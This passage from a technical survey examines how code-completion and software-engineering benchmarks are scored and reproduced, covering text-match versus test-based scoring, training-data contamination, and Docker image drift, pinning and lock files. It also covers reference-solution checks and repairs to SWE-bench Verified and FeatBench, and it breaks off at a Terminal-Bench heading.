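| Downloaded | 731 |
| Permissive licence and successful build | 302 |
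| Java language server started successfully | 100 |

The projects that remain probably have more conventional build files and fewer unusual dependencies than those that failed, which makes them convenient to test on but somewhat unrepresentative.

The completion test, DotPrompts, has 10,538 items from 1,420 methods. Each item stops after a dot, as in the 2021 dataset of Svyatkovskiy and colleagues, but the model must write the rest of the method, not just the next name. The scoring script puts the method back into the project and compiles the whole project from scratch.

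Agrawal and colleagues used the test to evaluate a way to keep a model from inventing names. Whenever the model writes a dot, their program queries the language server for the names that can follow and blocks all others. They gave each model six attempts per item. The prefix match in the table is the share of the original's tokens that the best of the six attempts reproduces before its first mistake.

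| Model | At least one attempt compiles | Prefix match |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 60.0% | 32.1% |
| SantaCoder with the language server | 73.0% | 34.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 62.7% | 38.8% |

With the language server's help, SantaCoder beats the much larger text-davinci-003 by ten points on compilation but trails it by more than four on prefix match. A benchmark that stored only text would have ranked text-davinci-003 higher. Compilation is a weak standard, though, since a method can compile and still return the wrong result.

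The paper describes the dataset as complete with environments and dependencies, but its appendix defines the release as a list of the 100 repositories plus their CodeQL databases. These databases let users search the analysed code with CodeQL, a code-analysis tool. To compile a new answer, users also need the project's files and packages, which they would probably have to download again. The appendix gives exact versions for Java, three build tools and CodeQL, but not for the language server.

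### RepoExec: tests written by a model

*RepoExec* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) tests whether a completed function works. A model receives a Python function's name, parameters and description, along with the project code that the original function uses, and has to write the body. Of the 355 tasks, 23% involve code from another file.

The team got the projects running with pipreqs, which works out a project's packages from its import statements. A line such as `import fetchlib` does not specify a version, so the resulting versions may differ from those the project's developers had installed.

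CodeLlama-13b generated the first tests and GPT-3.5 added more. If a test's expected value was wrong, the team replaced it with the original function's actual output. The team also ran each test ten times and discarded any whose result varied.

Ten consecutive runs can expose a test that depends on chance, but not one that will break after a package update. The substituted values were computed with the packages installed at the time, so if a later version of a package rounds numbers differently, the original function could fail a test based on its own output.

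The score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. When a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them pass, the estimate for one task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If four of ten attempts pass, pass@1 is 40% and pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or about 98%. The best model, CodeLlama-34b-Python, had a pass@1 of 42.9% and a pass@5 of 49.5%. The small difference means the model solved most tasks either nearly every time or never.

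These scores depend heavily on the tests. Adding GPT-3.5's tests lowered pass@1 by 4 to 5.5 points for the six models compared, on the same answers.

The tests can also be strict in ways that the description doesn't mention. One function, `reverse`, should return a string with its characters in the opposite order. A model wrote the obvious body:

```python
return input_string[::-1]
```

It failed because the original first checks that the input is a string and raises a special error if it isn't. The supplied context included the code for both the check and the error, but the description contained no instruction to use them.

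### REPOCOD: tests written by the projects' developers

*Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects, in the versions current in October 2024. It avoids generated tests by using projects that already have thorough ones. About half of the functions rely on other files in their project. The original solutions average 332 tokens, several times the length of those in RepoExec.

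Running a project's whole test suite for every answer would take too long, so the team identified the tests that depend on each function. It ran the suite once, replaced the function with a line that always fails, and ran the suite again. Any test that changed from a pass to a failure must depend on the function. Running only those tests reduced the average number of tests per task from 17,974 to 314 and the running time from 217 hours to 23.

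A test that already fails in the builders' installation, perhaps because a package is too new, can't change from a pass to a failure, so this method excludes it from the benchmark. The packages installed in late 2024 therefore helped determine what REPOCOD counts as correct.

GPT-4o did best. When it was given code found by a keyword search of the project, 27.4% of the functions it wrote passed all their tests. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to current models' abilities.

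Hugging Face's *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* describes a downloadable table that contains the prompt, the original function and a path to the list of relevant tests. One path begins `/usr/src/app/target_test_cases/`, a location on a prepared machine, probably inside a container image. Someone who downloads only the table can compare text but can't run the tests.

*RepoST* handles functions with awkward dependencies by copying each function and the project code it needs into a separate script, which can be tested without setting up the whole project. Its training set, built this way, has 7,415 functions from 832 repositories, compared with REPOCOD's 11 repositories. However, a function may behave differently in the script than in the real project. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) avoids this risk by running the projects' own tests.

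### What each benchmark fixes

The table summarises what the papers and data cards specify. The builders' scripts or container images may fix more.

| Benchmark | Files | Commit | Dependencies | Operating system | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoBench v1.1 | Target file and imported snippets | No | Not needed for scoring | Not needed for scoring | None, compares text |
| Long Code Arena (completion) | Target file and the project's text files | Yes | Not needed for scoring | Not needed for scoring | None, compares text |
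| PragmaticCode | Repository list and CodeQL databases | Not specified | Installed by the builders, not listed in the release | Not specified, though Java and build tools are | None, compiles the project |
| RepoExec | Function and the project code it uses | Not specified | Inferred from imports | Not specified | Written by models |
| REPOCOD | Project snapshot, outside the downloadable table | Not in the table | Needed, but not in the table | Not in the table | About 314 per function, from the developers |

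The two text benchmarks fix everything their scoring requires. Scoring requires more for the three runnable-project benchmarks, and their written descriptions specify a smaller share of it. Container images could supply most of what is missing if the builders publish them and the images remain available.

### A completion that fails exact match and passes the tests

The invented project introduced earlier contains the line `page = fetch(address, timeout=30)`, and the benchmark hides the arguments. Suppose the project also has a test that starts a local web server, which waits 20 seconds before replying, and checks that the page arrives. As before, version 2.0 of `fetchlib` renames the `timeout` parameter to `max_wait`.

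| Arguments | EM | ES | Test with `fetchlib` 1.0 | Test with `fetchlib` 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `address, timeout=30` (original) | 1 | 1 | passes | fails |
| `url=address, timeout=30` | 0 | 0.83 | passes | fails |
| `address, timeout=10` | 0 | 0.95 | fails | fails |
| `address, max_wait=30` | 0 | 0.65 | fails | passes |

With version 1.0 installed, the test corrects both of the text scores' mistakes. It accepts the second line, which only spells out the parameter name `url`, and rejects the third, which times out after ten seconds, even though the third has the highest edit similarity of the three alternatives.

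With version 2.0 installed, the original fails the test and only the last line passes, while the text scores stay the same. Execution-based scoring measures whether code works with a particular set of packages, so changing the packages changes what the score measures. A sensible precaution is to run the original solution first and set aside any item it fails.

The quality of the test matters too. If the server replied after two seconds instead of 20, the ten-second check would also pass with version 1.0.

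### How often do text and tests disagree?

Among the models tested on RepoExec, those that write code closer to the original usually pass more tests too. Hai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between edit similarity and pass@1. The correlation with pass@1 was 0.92 for CodeBLEU, a measure that also compares the structure of two programs.

The similarity scores of correct and incorrect functions overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. So a text score can't establish that a particular function works, though it can show that one model is generally much better than another. Text scores are also risky when the method under study affects one kind of error more than others, as the language server did for SantaCoder.

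Text matching is easier to defend for single lines than for whole functions. There are only a few natural ways to write the arguments of `fetch`, but two programmers given the same description will rarely write the same 20-line function, so exact match would be close to useless for tasks as long as REPOCOD's. For RepoBench and Long Code Arena, the convenience of stored text seems worth occasionally scoring a correct completion as zero.

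### The case against freezing a benchmark

A benchmark that never changes is easy to rerun, but models may eventually train on its answers. Liu and colleagues criticize RepoEval, an earlier completion benchmark, for this weakness because its 16 repositories are in the training data of StarCoder, one of the models they tested. REPOCOD carries the same risk because it uses popular projects such as seaborn, a plotting library that had been public for years before the benchmark appeared.

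Several builders tried to avoid this by selecting code by date:

| Benchmark | Date rule |
|---|---|
| Long Code Arena | Files added after 1 January 2022 |
| PragmaticCode | Repositories created after 31 March 2022 |
| ReccEval | Projects first released between 1 January and 28 April 2023 |
| RepoBench v1.0 | Repositories created between 9 February and 3 August 2023 |
| RepoBench v1.1 | GitHub data from 6 October to 31 December 2023 |

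A date rule protects a score only if the model's training data ends before the date. PragmaticCode's date was chosen to fall after the training cutoff of every model in the original evaluation. Long Code Arena's date was more than two years old when the paper came out, so it offered little protection even then. New models could now have trained on code from every period in the table.

New repositories can also contain old code. A project started in 2023 may include a file copied from 2018, which can't be detected from the repository's creation date. RepoBench excludes forks, and version 1.1 also excludes code that overlaps with The Stack v2, a large collection of training code. Date rules also favour young projects, which may have fewer tests and less settled designs than the software most programmers work on.

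The most prominent example of a benchmark losing its usefulness is SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing rather than completion. In SWE-bench, a model receives a project and a description of a problem and has to change the code so that the tests pass. The Verified subset, released in August 2024, contains 500 problems that engineers had confirmed were solvable. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, both because of contamination and because some tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had found that leading models could reproduce the original fixes for some tasks from memory.

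The first SWE-rebench study, from 2025, collected fresh bug-fixing tasks automatically. It compared models' results on those tasks with their results on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores. The comparison can't show by how much, because engineers had checked the Verified tasks by hand, so the fresh tasks could be harder, or more of them could be faulty. Comparing older and newer tasks from the same automatic process would be more convincing, especially if a model's scores dropped on tasks created just after its training data ended.

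OpenAI's finding is stronger evidence, because a model that recites a fix must have been trained on it. But it doesn't show how many points the memorised tasks added to the model's score.

### Dated releases, each with its own pins

All of this is compatible with fixed tests. If releases are dated and pinned, people can repeat an old result on the old set and test a new model on the newest one.

In a copy of SWE-rebench V2 on Hugging Face, every task has a creation date, a full commit hash, installation settings, a named container image and lists of the tests that should pass. The dates run from November 2014 to October 2025. One image name ends in `316-f52f0bf`, the task number followed by the start of the commit hash, so a user can check that the image matches the task. A team can use these fields to select only the tasks created after a model's training data ends, and can publish the list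 it used.

The price is that scores from different releases are hard to compare. RepoBench is a good illustration, because some of the same models have scores on both versions. These are their exact-match scores for Java:

| Model | v1.0, shorter inputs | v1.0, longer inputs | v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.8 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| StarCoderBase, 15 billion parameters | 37.4 | 32.5 | 39.3 |
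| CodeLlama-34B | 39.4 | 36.8 | 42.4 |

Every model scores higher on version 1.1 than on version 1.0. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since version 1.1 uses later code and the models stayed the same. The newer items may be easier. The mix of input lengths also changed, and a different team produced the scores for version 1.1. For version 1.0, Liu and colleagues ran compressed copies of the models to save computing time, and they warn that this may have affected the results.

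Three models have scores on both versions, which allows a rough conversion between them. On average, they scored 2.9 points higher on version 1.1 than on version 1.0 with its shorter inputs, and 6.2 points higher than on version 1.0 with its longer inputs. To compare a new model's 41% on version 1.1 with an old published score of 38%, a developer would therefore convert the 41% to about 38% if the old score used the shorter inputs, or about 35% if it used the longer ones.

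Running the old model on the new release is safer, because both models are then tested on the same items. This works for CodeLlama and StarCoder, whose files anybody can download and keep. Codex had the highest Java scores on version 1.0, but nobody can now test it on version 1.1.

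## Container images: how often they can be built and rebuilt

Benchmarks that run a project's tests need a working installation of that project, and SWE-rebench V2 supplies one for each task as a container image. A container is a program running with its own file system, separate from the rest of the computer. The image is the stored copy of that file system, including the project's code, its packages, Python and the system libraries. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, comes from the computer that runs the container.

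Most developers build images with Docker. They write instructions in a short text file called a Dockerfile, and Docker carries them out in order. The builders of a benchmark can publish the finished image, the Dockerfile or both. A team that downloads the image gets the same packages as the builders, but a team that has only the Dockerfile must install everything again and may get newer packages or an error.

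### A Dockerfile with two changeable lines

A Dockerfile for the invented project that uses `fetchlib` could have five lines:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim
WORKDIR /project
COPY . .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "-m", "pytest"]
```

The requirements file contains `fetchlib>=1.0` and `pytest`, a program that runs tests.

| Line | What it does | Can its result change? |
|---|---|---|
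| `FROM` | Starts from a published image with Python and a small Linux system (the base image) | **Yes**, the label `3.12-slim` moves to newer images as they come out |
| `WORKDIR` | Creates a folder and works in it | No |
| `COPY` | Copies in the project's files | No, if they come from one fixed commit |
| `RUN` | Installs the packages | **Yes**, pip picks the newest versions that fit |
| `CMD` | Records the command that starts the tests | No, though the tests may give different results |

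An image built before the release of `fetchlib` 2.0 contains version 1.0, and one built afterward contains 2.0. Both builds succeed without a warning, but the project's call to `fetch` fails in the newer image because version 2.0 renames one of the function's parameters.

### The first build

Getting an image to work even once can take a lot of labour. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight kinds of programming task, started with about 50,000 code changes from GitHub. Scripts read each project's configuration files, wrote a Dockerfile, built the image and ran the project's tests. About 2% of the builds worked. Thirty expert annotators then read the error logs and fixed problems such as missing packages and conflicting versions, which raised the share to about 8%, or roughly 4,000 images. By these figures, the annotators repaired about 3,000 images, an average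 of about 100 each.

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, used an AI agent for most of this work. The agent started in a plain Ubuntu container, downloaded the project at the right commit and installed packages, compilers and libraries until the existing tests ran. The team turned the successful commands into a Dockerfile, built the image and ran the relevant tests five times, dropping tasks with inconsistent results. For one type of task, about 800 of 3,000 candidates remained. For another, which involved moving a project to a new version of a library, about 1,000 of 7,000 remained. Human reviewers then narrowed the whole benchmark to 500 tasks.

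Five runs catch only some of the unreliable tests. A test that fails at random one time in ten has a 59% chance of passing all five. With three runs, as used for the SWE-rebench V2 dataset on Hugging Face, the chance is 73%.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of automatic builders. It contains 334 tasks from 40 projects in nine programming languages. For each task, a system receives the project, a description of a bug and the correct fix. It must produce a working environment and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Standard installation commands were enough to prepare the environment for only 67 tasks.

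| System | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch, 2025 | Average of ten models | 8.9% |
| SWE-Builder, 2025 | DeepSeek-v3.1, the best of the ten | 37.7% |
| DockSmith, February 2026 | A model trained to build Docker environments | 39.7% |
| MEnvAgent, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 46.4% |
| SpecBuild, October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 58.4% |

The DockSmith result is from *DockSmith* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and the two most recent results are from *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own system, SpecBuild, tries several approaches at once, such as different base images, and returns the first environment that its agent reports as ready. With GPT-5.5, this took about 21 minutes and cost $3.12 per task. The agent submitted an environment for 75% of the tasks, and more than a fifth of those submissions did not work. The tests therefore still need to be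 run after an agent reports that an environment is ready.

These rates understate how often the image builds, because a bad test also counts as a failure. In Fu and colleagues' runs with SWE-Builder, the image failed to build 36% of the time, and most of the other failures came from the test scripts. SWE-Builder's success rate also varied by language, averaging 54.5% on the Go tasks but only about 11% on the Java ones.

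Python projects can be much easier to build if the builder doesn't also have to reproduce a bug. *EvoConfig* (2026) describes an agent system that produced working environments for 370 of 420 Python projects (88%), compared with 86% for an earlier agent. On the same projects, the success rate was 6% for pipreqs, the tool that RepoExec's builders used to infer packages from import statements. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports 67% to 91% on scientific software, depending on the model. The 2% from SWE-Compass reflects a simple script applied to difficult projects, so a team starting today should expect to do far better.

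A project's own Dockerfile often fails to build. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) found that 9% of randomly chosen repositories with Dockerfiles built successfully, compared with 19.5% of those that scored well on a quality measure. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built images from 56% of 2,000 repositories. That sample included only projects with at least five stars that had changed a Dockerfile in 2024, which probably explains much of the difference.

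Some Dockerfiles do not match the code in their own repository. *Taming the Drift* (2026) describes a commit in httpx, a Go tool (not the Python library of that name), that raised the required Go version to 1.23.0. The Dockerfile still started from an image with Go 1.21.4, so the build failed. Anyone building a benchmark from that commit would hit this failure even if nothing outside the repository had changed. The best automatic method in the study repaired 35% of 1,040 such cases.

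### Rebuilding images from 2023

A Dockerfile that builds on the day of release can fail to build later. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, measured how often this happens. In GitHub Actions records captured in October 2023, they found 5,298 successful Docker builds whose conditions they could recreate, with the exact commit and build settings for each. Most earlier studies lacked this information, so they could not distinguish a Dockerfile that had stopped working from one that had never worked.

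Less than two years after the original builds, the team ran each Dockerfile again in a fresh virtual machine and judged the result by three grades:

| Grade | What it requires | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Still builds | Docker completes every instruction | 3,836 of 5,298 (72%) |
| Same component versions | The old and new images contain the same packages in the same versions | 70 of 1,096 (6%) |
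| Identical bits | The old and new images have the same hash | None |

Checking versions requires the original image. The team found locations for 3,620 original images in the build logs but could download only 1,541. For 1,096 of these, the Dockerfile still worked and a scanning program could list the packages in both the original and rebuilt images. If the 6% also holds for the images the team could not compare, only about 5% of the original 5,298 builds would still work and install the same versions.

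More images pass if the comparison ignores small updates. A quarter (271) had no changes beyond the third part of a version number, such as from 2.4.1 to 2.4.3. Another 135 had the same packages with the same major versions (the first part of the number), bringing the total to 406, or 37%. About half (573) had the same packages, regardless of version.

In half of the rebuilt images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version, or about 45 packages in an image with 200. Most of these updates were small. When the team counted only packages that had changed major version or were missing from one image, the median share was 1%. Many changes would not affect a benchmark, since its tests may never use the changed packages, but even one changed package can affect the results if the hidden code calls it.

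A benchmark needs the middle grade. An image that merely builds may contain the wrong `fetchlib`, while bit-for-bit identity is unnecessary because images can differ in ways that don't affect the tests. Solarin built 1,123 Dockerfiles twice on the same system and got identical images for only 30 (2.7%). Standardising the timestamps made another 209 pairs identical. The remaining differences were often in log files and caches, though a fifth of the image pairs he inspected also had different compiled files. Bit-for-bit identity matters mainly for security, because it lets an outsider confirm that a published image came from its published recipe.

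None of the builds in Malka and colleagues' sample used the setting that standardises timestamps, so it was almost inevitable that no images would be identical. When the team compared only file contents, four images matched completely.

### Why the builds fail

A missing base image accounted for only 43 of the 1,462 failures. Malka and colleagues attribute failures more generally to missing downloads and changes in the build environment.

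Nourry and Higo (2026), in *RELAY*, tried to rebuild the software for 14,159 old crash reports from OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches open-source software for inputs that make it crash. Every report specified the source code's revision, but 69.7% of the attempts failed. Typical causes were retired base images, old package versions that a server no longer offered, installers that had moved and dead download links.

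The failure rate for the OSS-Fuzz build attempts is much higher than the 28% for the 2023 builds, but the two are not directly comparable because OSS-Fuzz projects include a lot of C and C++ code and the attempts also had to pass a verification step. Some failures were temporary. Of the cases the team tried to repair, 11.7% later built without any repair.

The failures were repetitive, which made them easier to fix. Ten error patterns covered 31% of the 4,513 failures with detailed logs. The team used a language model to write general repair rules, such as redirecting a dead download link to a working archive, and 52 rules contributed to 469 restored builds. However, in a check of 49 restored builds, 25 also built without the repair.

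A restored build may not behave like the original. Only 53% of the 469 restored programs crashed on the recorded input. The rebuild may not be the cause, because earlier work on OSS-Fuzz found archived original programs that didn't crash either. Still, a team that repairs a benchmark's Dockerfile should check the tests as well as the build.

### Which practices helped?

Malka and colleagues tested 22 recommendations from the literature, including pinning packages, deleting temporary files and starting from official base images. Dockerfiles that pinned their base image were more likely to still build than those that used the `latest` tag, which can point to different images over time. But together the recommendations explained only about 5% of the variation in whether a build still worked, and 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version. Some pinning rules were associated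 with slightly worse results on some measures.

Pinning a package to an exact version can make a rebuilt image more faithful to the original, but the build can fail if the server deletes that version, as some Linux package servers do with old releases. A Dockerfile that doesn't specify a version would install the newer release and keep building.

The study also provides little evidence about thorough pinning. Its check for Python packages covers the Dockerfile but not the requirements file, so `pip install -r requirements.txt` passes even when the file contains only version ranges, and the five-line example would count as following the rule.

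Expert-written Dockerfiles did better. The team rebuilt 121 Dockerfiles for Docker's official images, also from October 2023, and 106 (88%) still worked. This suggests careful maintenance helps, although official images may also install fewer unusual packages than ordinary projects.

### Lock files, hashes, date limits and digests

Two edits would fix both changeable lines in the five-line Dockerfile:

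```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest>
RUN pip install --require-hashes --no-deps -r requirements.lock
```

The digest is a hash of the base image and pins it the way a commit hash pins a repository's files. A digest can also identify a benchmark's finished images. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) starts each agent's run from an image pinned this way.

The lock file `requirements.lock` lists an exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies. The option `--no-deps` stops pip from adding anything not on the list. *Use “pip install” safely* recommends both options in the example, plus `--only-binary :all:`, which makes pip reject packages that it would have to build from source. Without that option, the installed files can depend on the compiler in the image.

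A Dockerfile can look reproducible even if it doesn't list every package version. Solarin's example uses `pip install flask==3.0.0`, and his two builds were identical. But the command only fixes the version of Flask, a library for building websites, and not the versions of the packages Flask depends on, so the same Dockerfile could produce a different image a year later.

With pip's `--require-hashes` option, every entry in the lock file must include the package file's hash. According to pip's documentation, this protects even against a compromised index. PyPI also supplies a hash with every download link, but PyPA, the group that maintains pip, warns that this hash protects only against damaged downloads. Someone who tampered with the file on the server could change that hash too, so the trusted hash has to be in the project's own file.

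A date limit is useful when nobody made a lock file at the time. The `--exclude-newer` option in the installer uv ignores every package file published after a given date, and pip has a similar option, `--uploaded-prior-to`. Willison's *uv pip install --exclude-newer example* describes a project that automatically sets the limit to the date of the latest commit. A team rebuilding the 2021 dataset from its list of repositories could set the limit to March 2020, the best available guess for the download date.

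The result is only approximate, because the original team may have installed its packages months earlier. The index also has to publish upload dates. Both options may fail on Artifactory, a server that companies use to store packages, unless an administrator turns on the feature that supplies the dates (Choy, 2026, *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip*).

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open | If the original file is deleted |
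|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file | The version of every listed package | The exact files, unless it includes hashes | The installation fails |
| File hashes | The contents of each package file | Python and the system libraries | The installation fails |
| Date limit | The latest date for any package | Whether the original team had the same versions | The installer may choose another version |
| Image digest | Everything in the base image | Everything that later instructions download | The build fails at the first line |

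PyPI lets maintainers "yank" a faulty release, which leaves the file available but marks it for installers to avoid. pip still installs a yanked release if the requirements pin that exact version, so a lock file continues to work. With a version range or a date limit, pip skips the yanked release and installs another if one qualifies. The build then succeeds with a release the original team didn't use, which is worse for a benchmark than a failed build because the change can go unnoticed.

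Deleting a base image from the server that distributes it (purging) does not affect finished images already stored elsewhere, because they include the base image's files. It does prevent new builds from a Dockerfile that names the deleted image by digest. A team could switch to a similar base image, but would then have to check that the tests still behave as before.

### Why a benchmark may need both

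A stored image is the safest way to repeat an old score because the versions in it cannot change. Nobody has to reinstall anything, or find a suitable Python as users of PyEnvs must.

The image must contain everything the tests use. If a test downloads a data file each time it runs, storing the image does not preserve that file. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) disables the network during tests, so every download has to happen while Docker builds the image. A missing file then causes a failure before the benchmark's release instead of years later.

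Images take up a lot of space. The images SWE-Builder produced in Fu and colleagues' experiments averaged about 1 GB. At that size, the 4,000 images behind SWE-Compass would need up to 4 TB, although images built on the same base can share some storage. A Dockerfile is usually smaller than a page of text, so a benchmark can keep thousands of them in an ordinary repository.

An image is also tied to a processor type. One built for the Intel and AMD chips in most servers will not run directly on the ARM chips in recent Apple laptops. It can run there under emulation, but the tests will be slower. A team that has the Dockerfile can try to build an image for the new processor, if the packages support it.

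It is hard to tell from an image how it was built, or to replace one component without disturbing the others. A Dockerfile shows each build step in order, so a reviewer who suspects that a benchmark uses the wrong library version, or who wants to try a newer language server, may need to change only one line.

A published image may not stay available. In Malka and colleagues' study, 72% of the Dockerfiles still worked after less than two years, but only 43% of the images with a known location were still available. Many of those images came from routine builds, and developers often delete such images. Benchmark creators have more reason to keep their images, and can put a second copy in a research archive instead of relying on one company's server.

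For a benchmark that runs code, publishing both the image and the Dockerfile seems worth the extra work. Later teams can use the image while it is available and runs on their machines, then rebuild from the Dockerfile after that. The builders should also publish the list of package versions in the image, so that a team that has to rebuild can compare versions and notice, for example, that it has `fetchlib` 2.0 instead of 1.0.

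## SWE-bench Verified, FeatBench and Terminal-Bench: when correct solutions fail

A stored image should keep a benchmark's tests working as they did on the day of release. People have rerun three well-known benchmarks and published what broke, which shows how well this works in practice. The model must fix a bug in an existing project in SWE-bench Verified, add a feature in FeatBench, and finish a job on the command line, such as compiling an old program, in Terminal-Bench. These tasks are larger than code completion, but a completion benchmark that runs tests needs the same kind of environment and can break in the same ways.

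### Two answers with known scores

Before testing a model, a team can check the benchmark by submitting two answers whose correct scores it already knows. The reference solution, usually the change the project's developers made, should score 100%, and an empty answer, which changes nothing, should score 0%. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) recommends both runs for every benchmark. They take few resources because neither needs a model.

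In the invented project, the reference solution consists of the original arguments, `address, timeout=30`. If somebody has rebuilt the environment with `fetchlib` 2.0, this answer fails, and the team can repair the environment before attributing failures to a model. An empty answer leaves `fetch()` without an address, which should make the test fail. If the test passes anyway, it probably never reaches that line.

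Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which presents two coding models, describes the same two checks on training tasks made from public commits. Between 30,000 and 60,000 of about 236,000 commits passed the checks and further filters for popularity and code quality.

### SWE-bench Verified: mostly the team's own set-up

The Centre for Software Excellence, a research group working on a corporate network, ran the reference solutions for all 500 tasks in three set-ups:

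| Set-up | Reference solutions that passed |
|---|---|
| First images, corporate network | 454 (90.8%) |
| Official images downloaded again, corporate network | 481 (96.2%) |
| New environment outside the corporate network, ten runs | 491 in all ten runs (98.2%) |

The centre suspects it built its first images incorrectly. Some of the 19 failures in the second set-up came from the network, because the team had to add proxy settings to every container, which broke several projects' tests. In the third set-up, two tasks each passed in nine of the ten runs and seven failed every time, for an average pass rate of 98.56%. So only about nine of the original 46 failures were related to the benchmark itself.

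The centre argues that a gap between 78% and 81% means little when the reference solutions' own score fluctuates by a point or two. That is a fair warning about comparing scores from different set-ups. The argument is much weaker when one team tests both models on the same machines, because within the third set-up the number of passing reference solutions could vary only between 491 and 493, or 0.4 points.

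Running the reference solutions can also fail to reveal a fault in the program that operates the model. SWE-bench's images install the project in `/testbed`. OpenHands, the program the centre used, copied the files to another folder, and the model edited the copy. The tests then ran on the unedited project, so every answer was scored as if the model had changed nothing.

Poolside lists the faults it repaired in individual tasks:

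| Task | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| astropy-8872 | The image has version 68.0.0 of setuptools, a tool for building packages, which raises a warning that makes the task fail | Install version 58.0.0 |
| astropy-7606 | pytest reports `test_compose_roundtrip[unit0]`, but the dataset expects `test_compose_roundtrip[]` | Correct the name |
| sphinx-8475 | A test requests a page from w3.org, which refuses the request | Accept the refusal |
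| django-10097 | An error can occur while the tests are shutting down their database | Ignore that exact error if nothing else fails |
| Eight tasks from requests | The tests call the website httpbin.org, which can return errors under heavy load | Answer the calls locally, with the website as a fallback |

Only the first is plainly a wrong package version. The image did pin the package, but to a version that doesn't suit the task, so pinning preserved the mistake.

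Many teams leave out tasks that they can't run. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that it excludes 16 of the benchmark's tasks, typically because their tests need a network connection or their specified packages don't fit the project. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect on scores is usually tiny. Excluding Epoch AI's 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, and couldn't change any score by more than 3.2 points.

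*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* cites contamination as a main reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. A perfect environment would not have prevented that contamination.

### FeatBench: from 37% to 99.8%

FeatBench has 156 tasks from 25 Python projects. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), its builders chose changes that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any, and a language model rewrote the developers' descriptions to remove hints about the code. A solution must pass tests that failed before the change, without breaking any that already passed.

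When the Centre for Software Excellence ran the reference solutions in the official images, just over a third passed. Tasks from Conan, a package manager for C and C++, make up about a third of the benchmark, and all of them failed, apparently because of a configuration problem with the build tool CMake. The centre's best guess is environment drift. The builders' result files support this, because they list GPT-5 as having solved some tasks on which the reference solution now fails. Alternatively, the builders' machines may have had something the images lack.

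The repairs took several attempts:

| Set-up | Tasks | Runs | Reference solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test program | 156 | 5 | 37.31% |
| Patches to the environments' dependencies | 156 | 5 | 83.33% |
| Same patches, keeping only tasks that had passed all five runs | 112 | 8 | 98.66% |
| Harbor | 156 | 10 | 95.19% |
| Harbor, after removing one task and a few tests | 155 | 10 | 99.81% |

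Harbor is a program that runs many agents and benchmarks in containers. It replaced FeatBench's original test program, which could handle only one task at a time and took almost a week to run an experiment.

The first patches nearly doubled GPT-5's score, from 21.8% (34 solved tasks) to 41.03% (64). A rival model with a score of 35% would look much better than GPT-5 before the patches and clearly worse after them. The paper that introduced FeatBench reports 29.94% for GPT-5.

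Dividing the model's score by the reference solution's does not reliably correct for a broken environment. For GPT-5, it gives 58% before the patches (21.8 / 37.31) and 49% after them (41.03 / 83.33). The nine-point difference suggests that the broken tasks were not a random sample. About half of them came from Conan alone, and those may be harder than the rest.

Many tasks remained unreliable after the first patches. Over 20 runs, only 66 of the 156 reference solutions (42.3%) passed every time, although about 83% passed in an average run. The two figures are compatible because a task that passes 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Keeping only the 112 most reliable tasks solved most of the problem but removed 28% of the benchmark.

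The centre eventually traced the failures to four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Some images lacked modules or had the wrong configuration | Install or configure them |
| Memory | Tests in some large projects ran out of memory | Set a suitable limit for each task |
| Parallel tests | Some tests failed when a tool called xdist ran them at the same time as others | Run them separately |
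| Test selection | Asking pytest for individual tests caused failures | Run the whole file and read only the results that count |

Only the first row concerns installed software, and it seems to have mattered most. The initial dependency patches recovered 46 of the 62.5 points between the worst and best results. The centre fixed the other three kinds together with the last missing modules, so the effect of each is unknown.

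Removing whatever the reference solution fails always raises its pass rate, so it matters how much the centre removed. In the last step, it dropped one task and 0.2% of the test cases. One task can account for at most 0.6 points of the rise from 95.19% to 99.81%, so most of the rise presumably came from removing a few unreliable tests. In the final version, seven of the ten runs had no failures, and the average implies that the other three had one each.

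The centre also added its patches to the original test program, where 87.71% of reference solutions passed, or 94.36% with automatic retries. One retry raises the pass rate of a test that passes 90% of the time to 99%, but it also gives a wrong answer a second chance to pass by luck.

### Terminal-Bench: 28 repairs in 89 tasks

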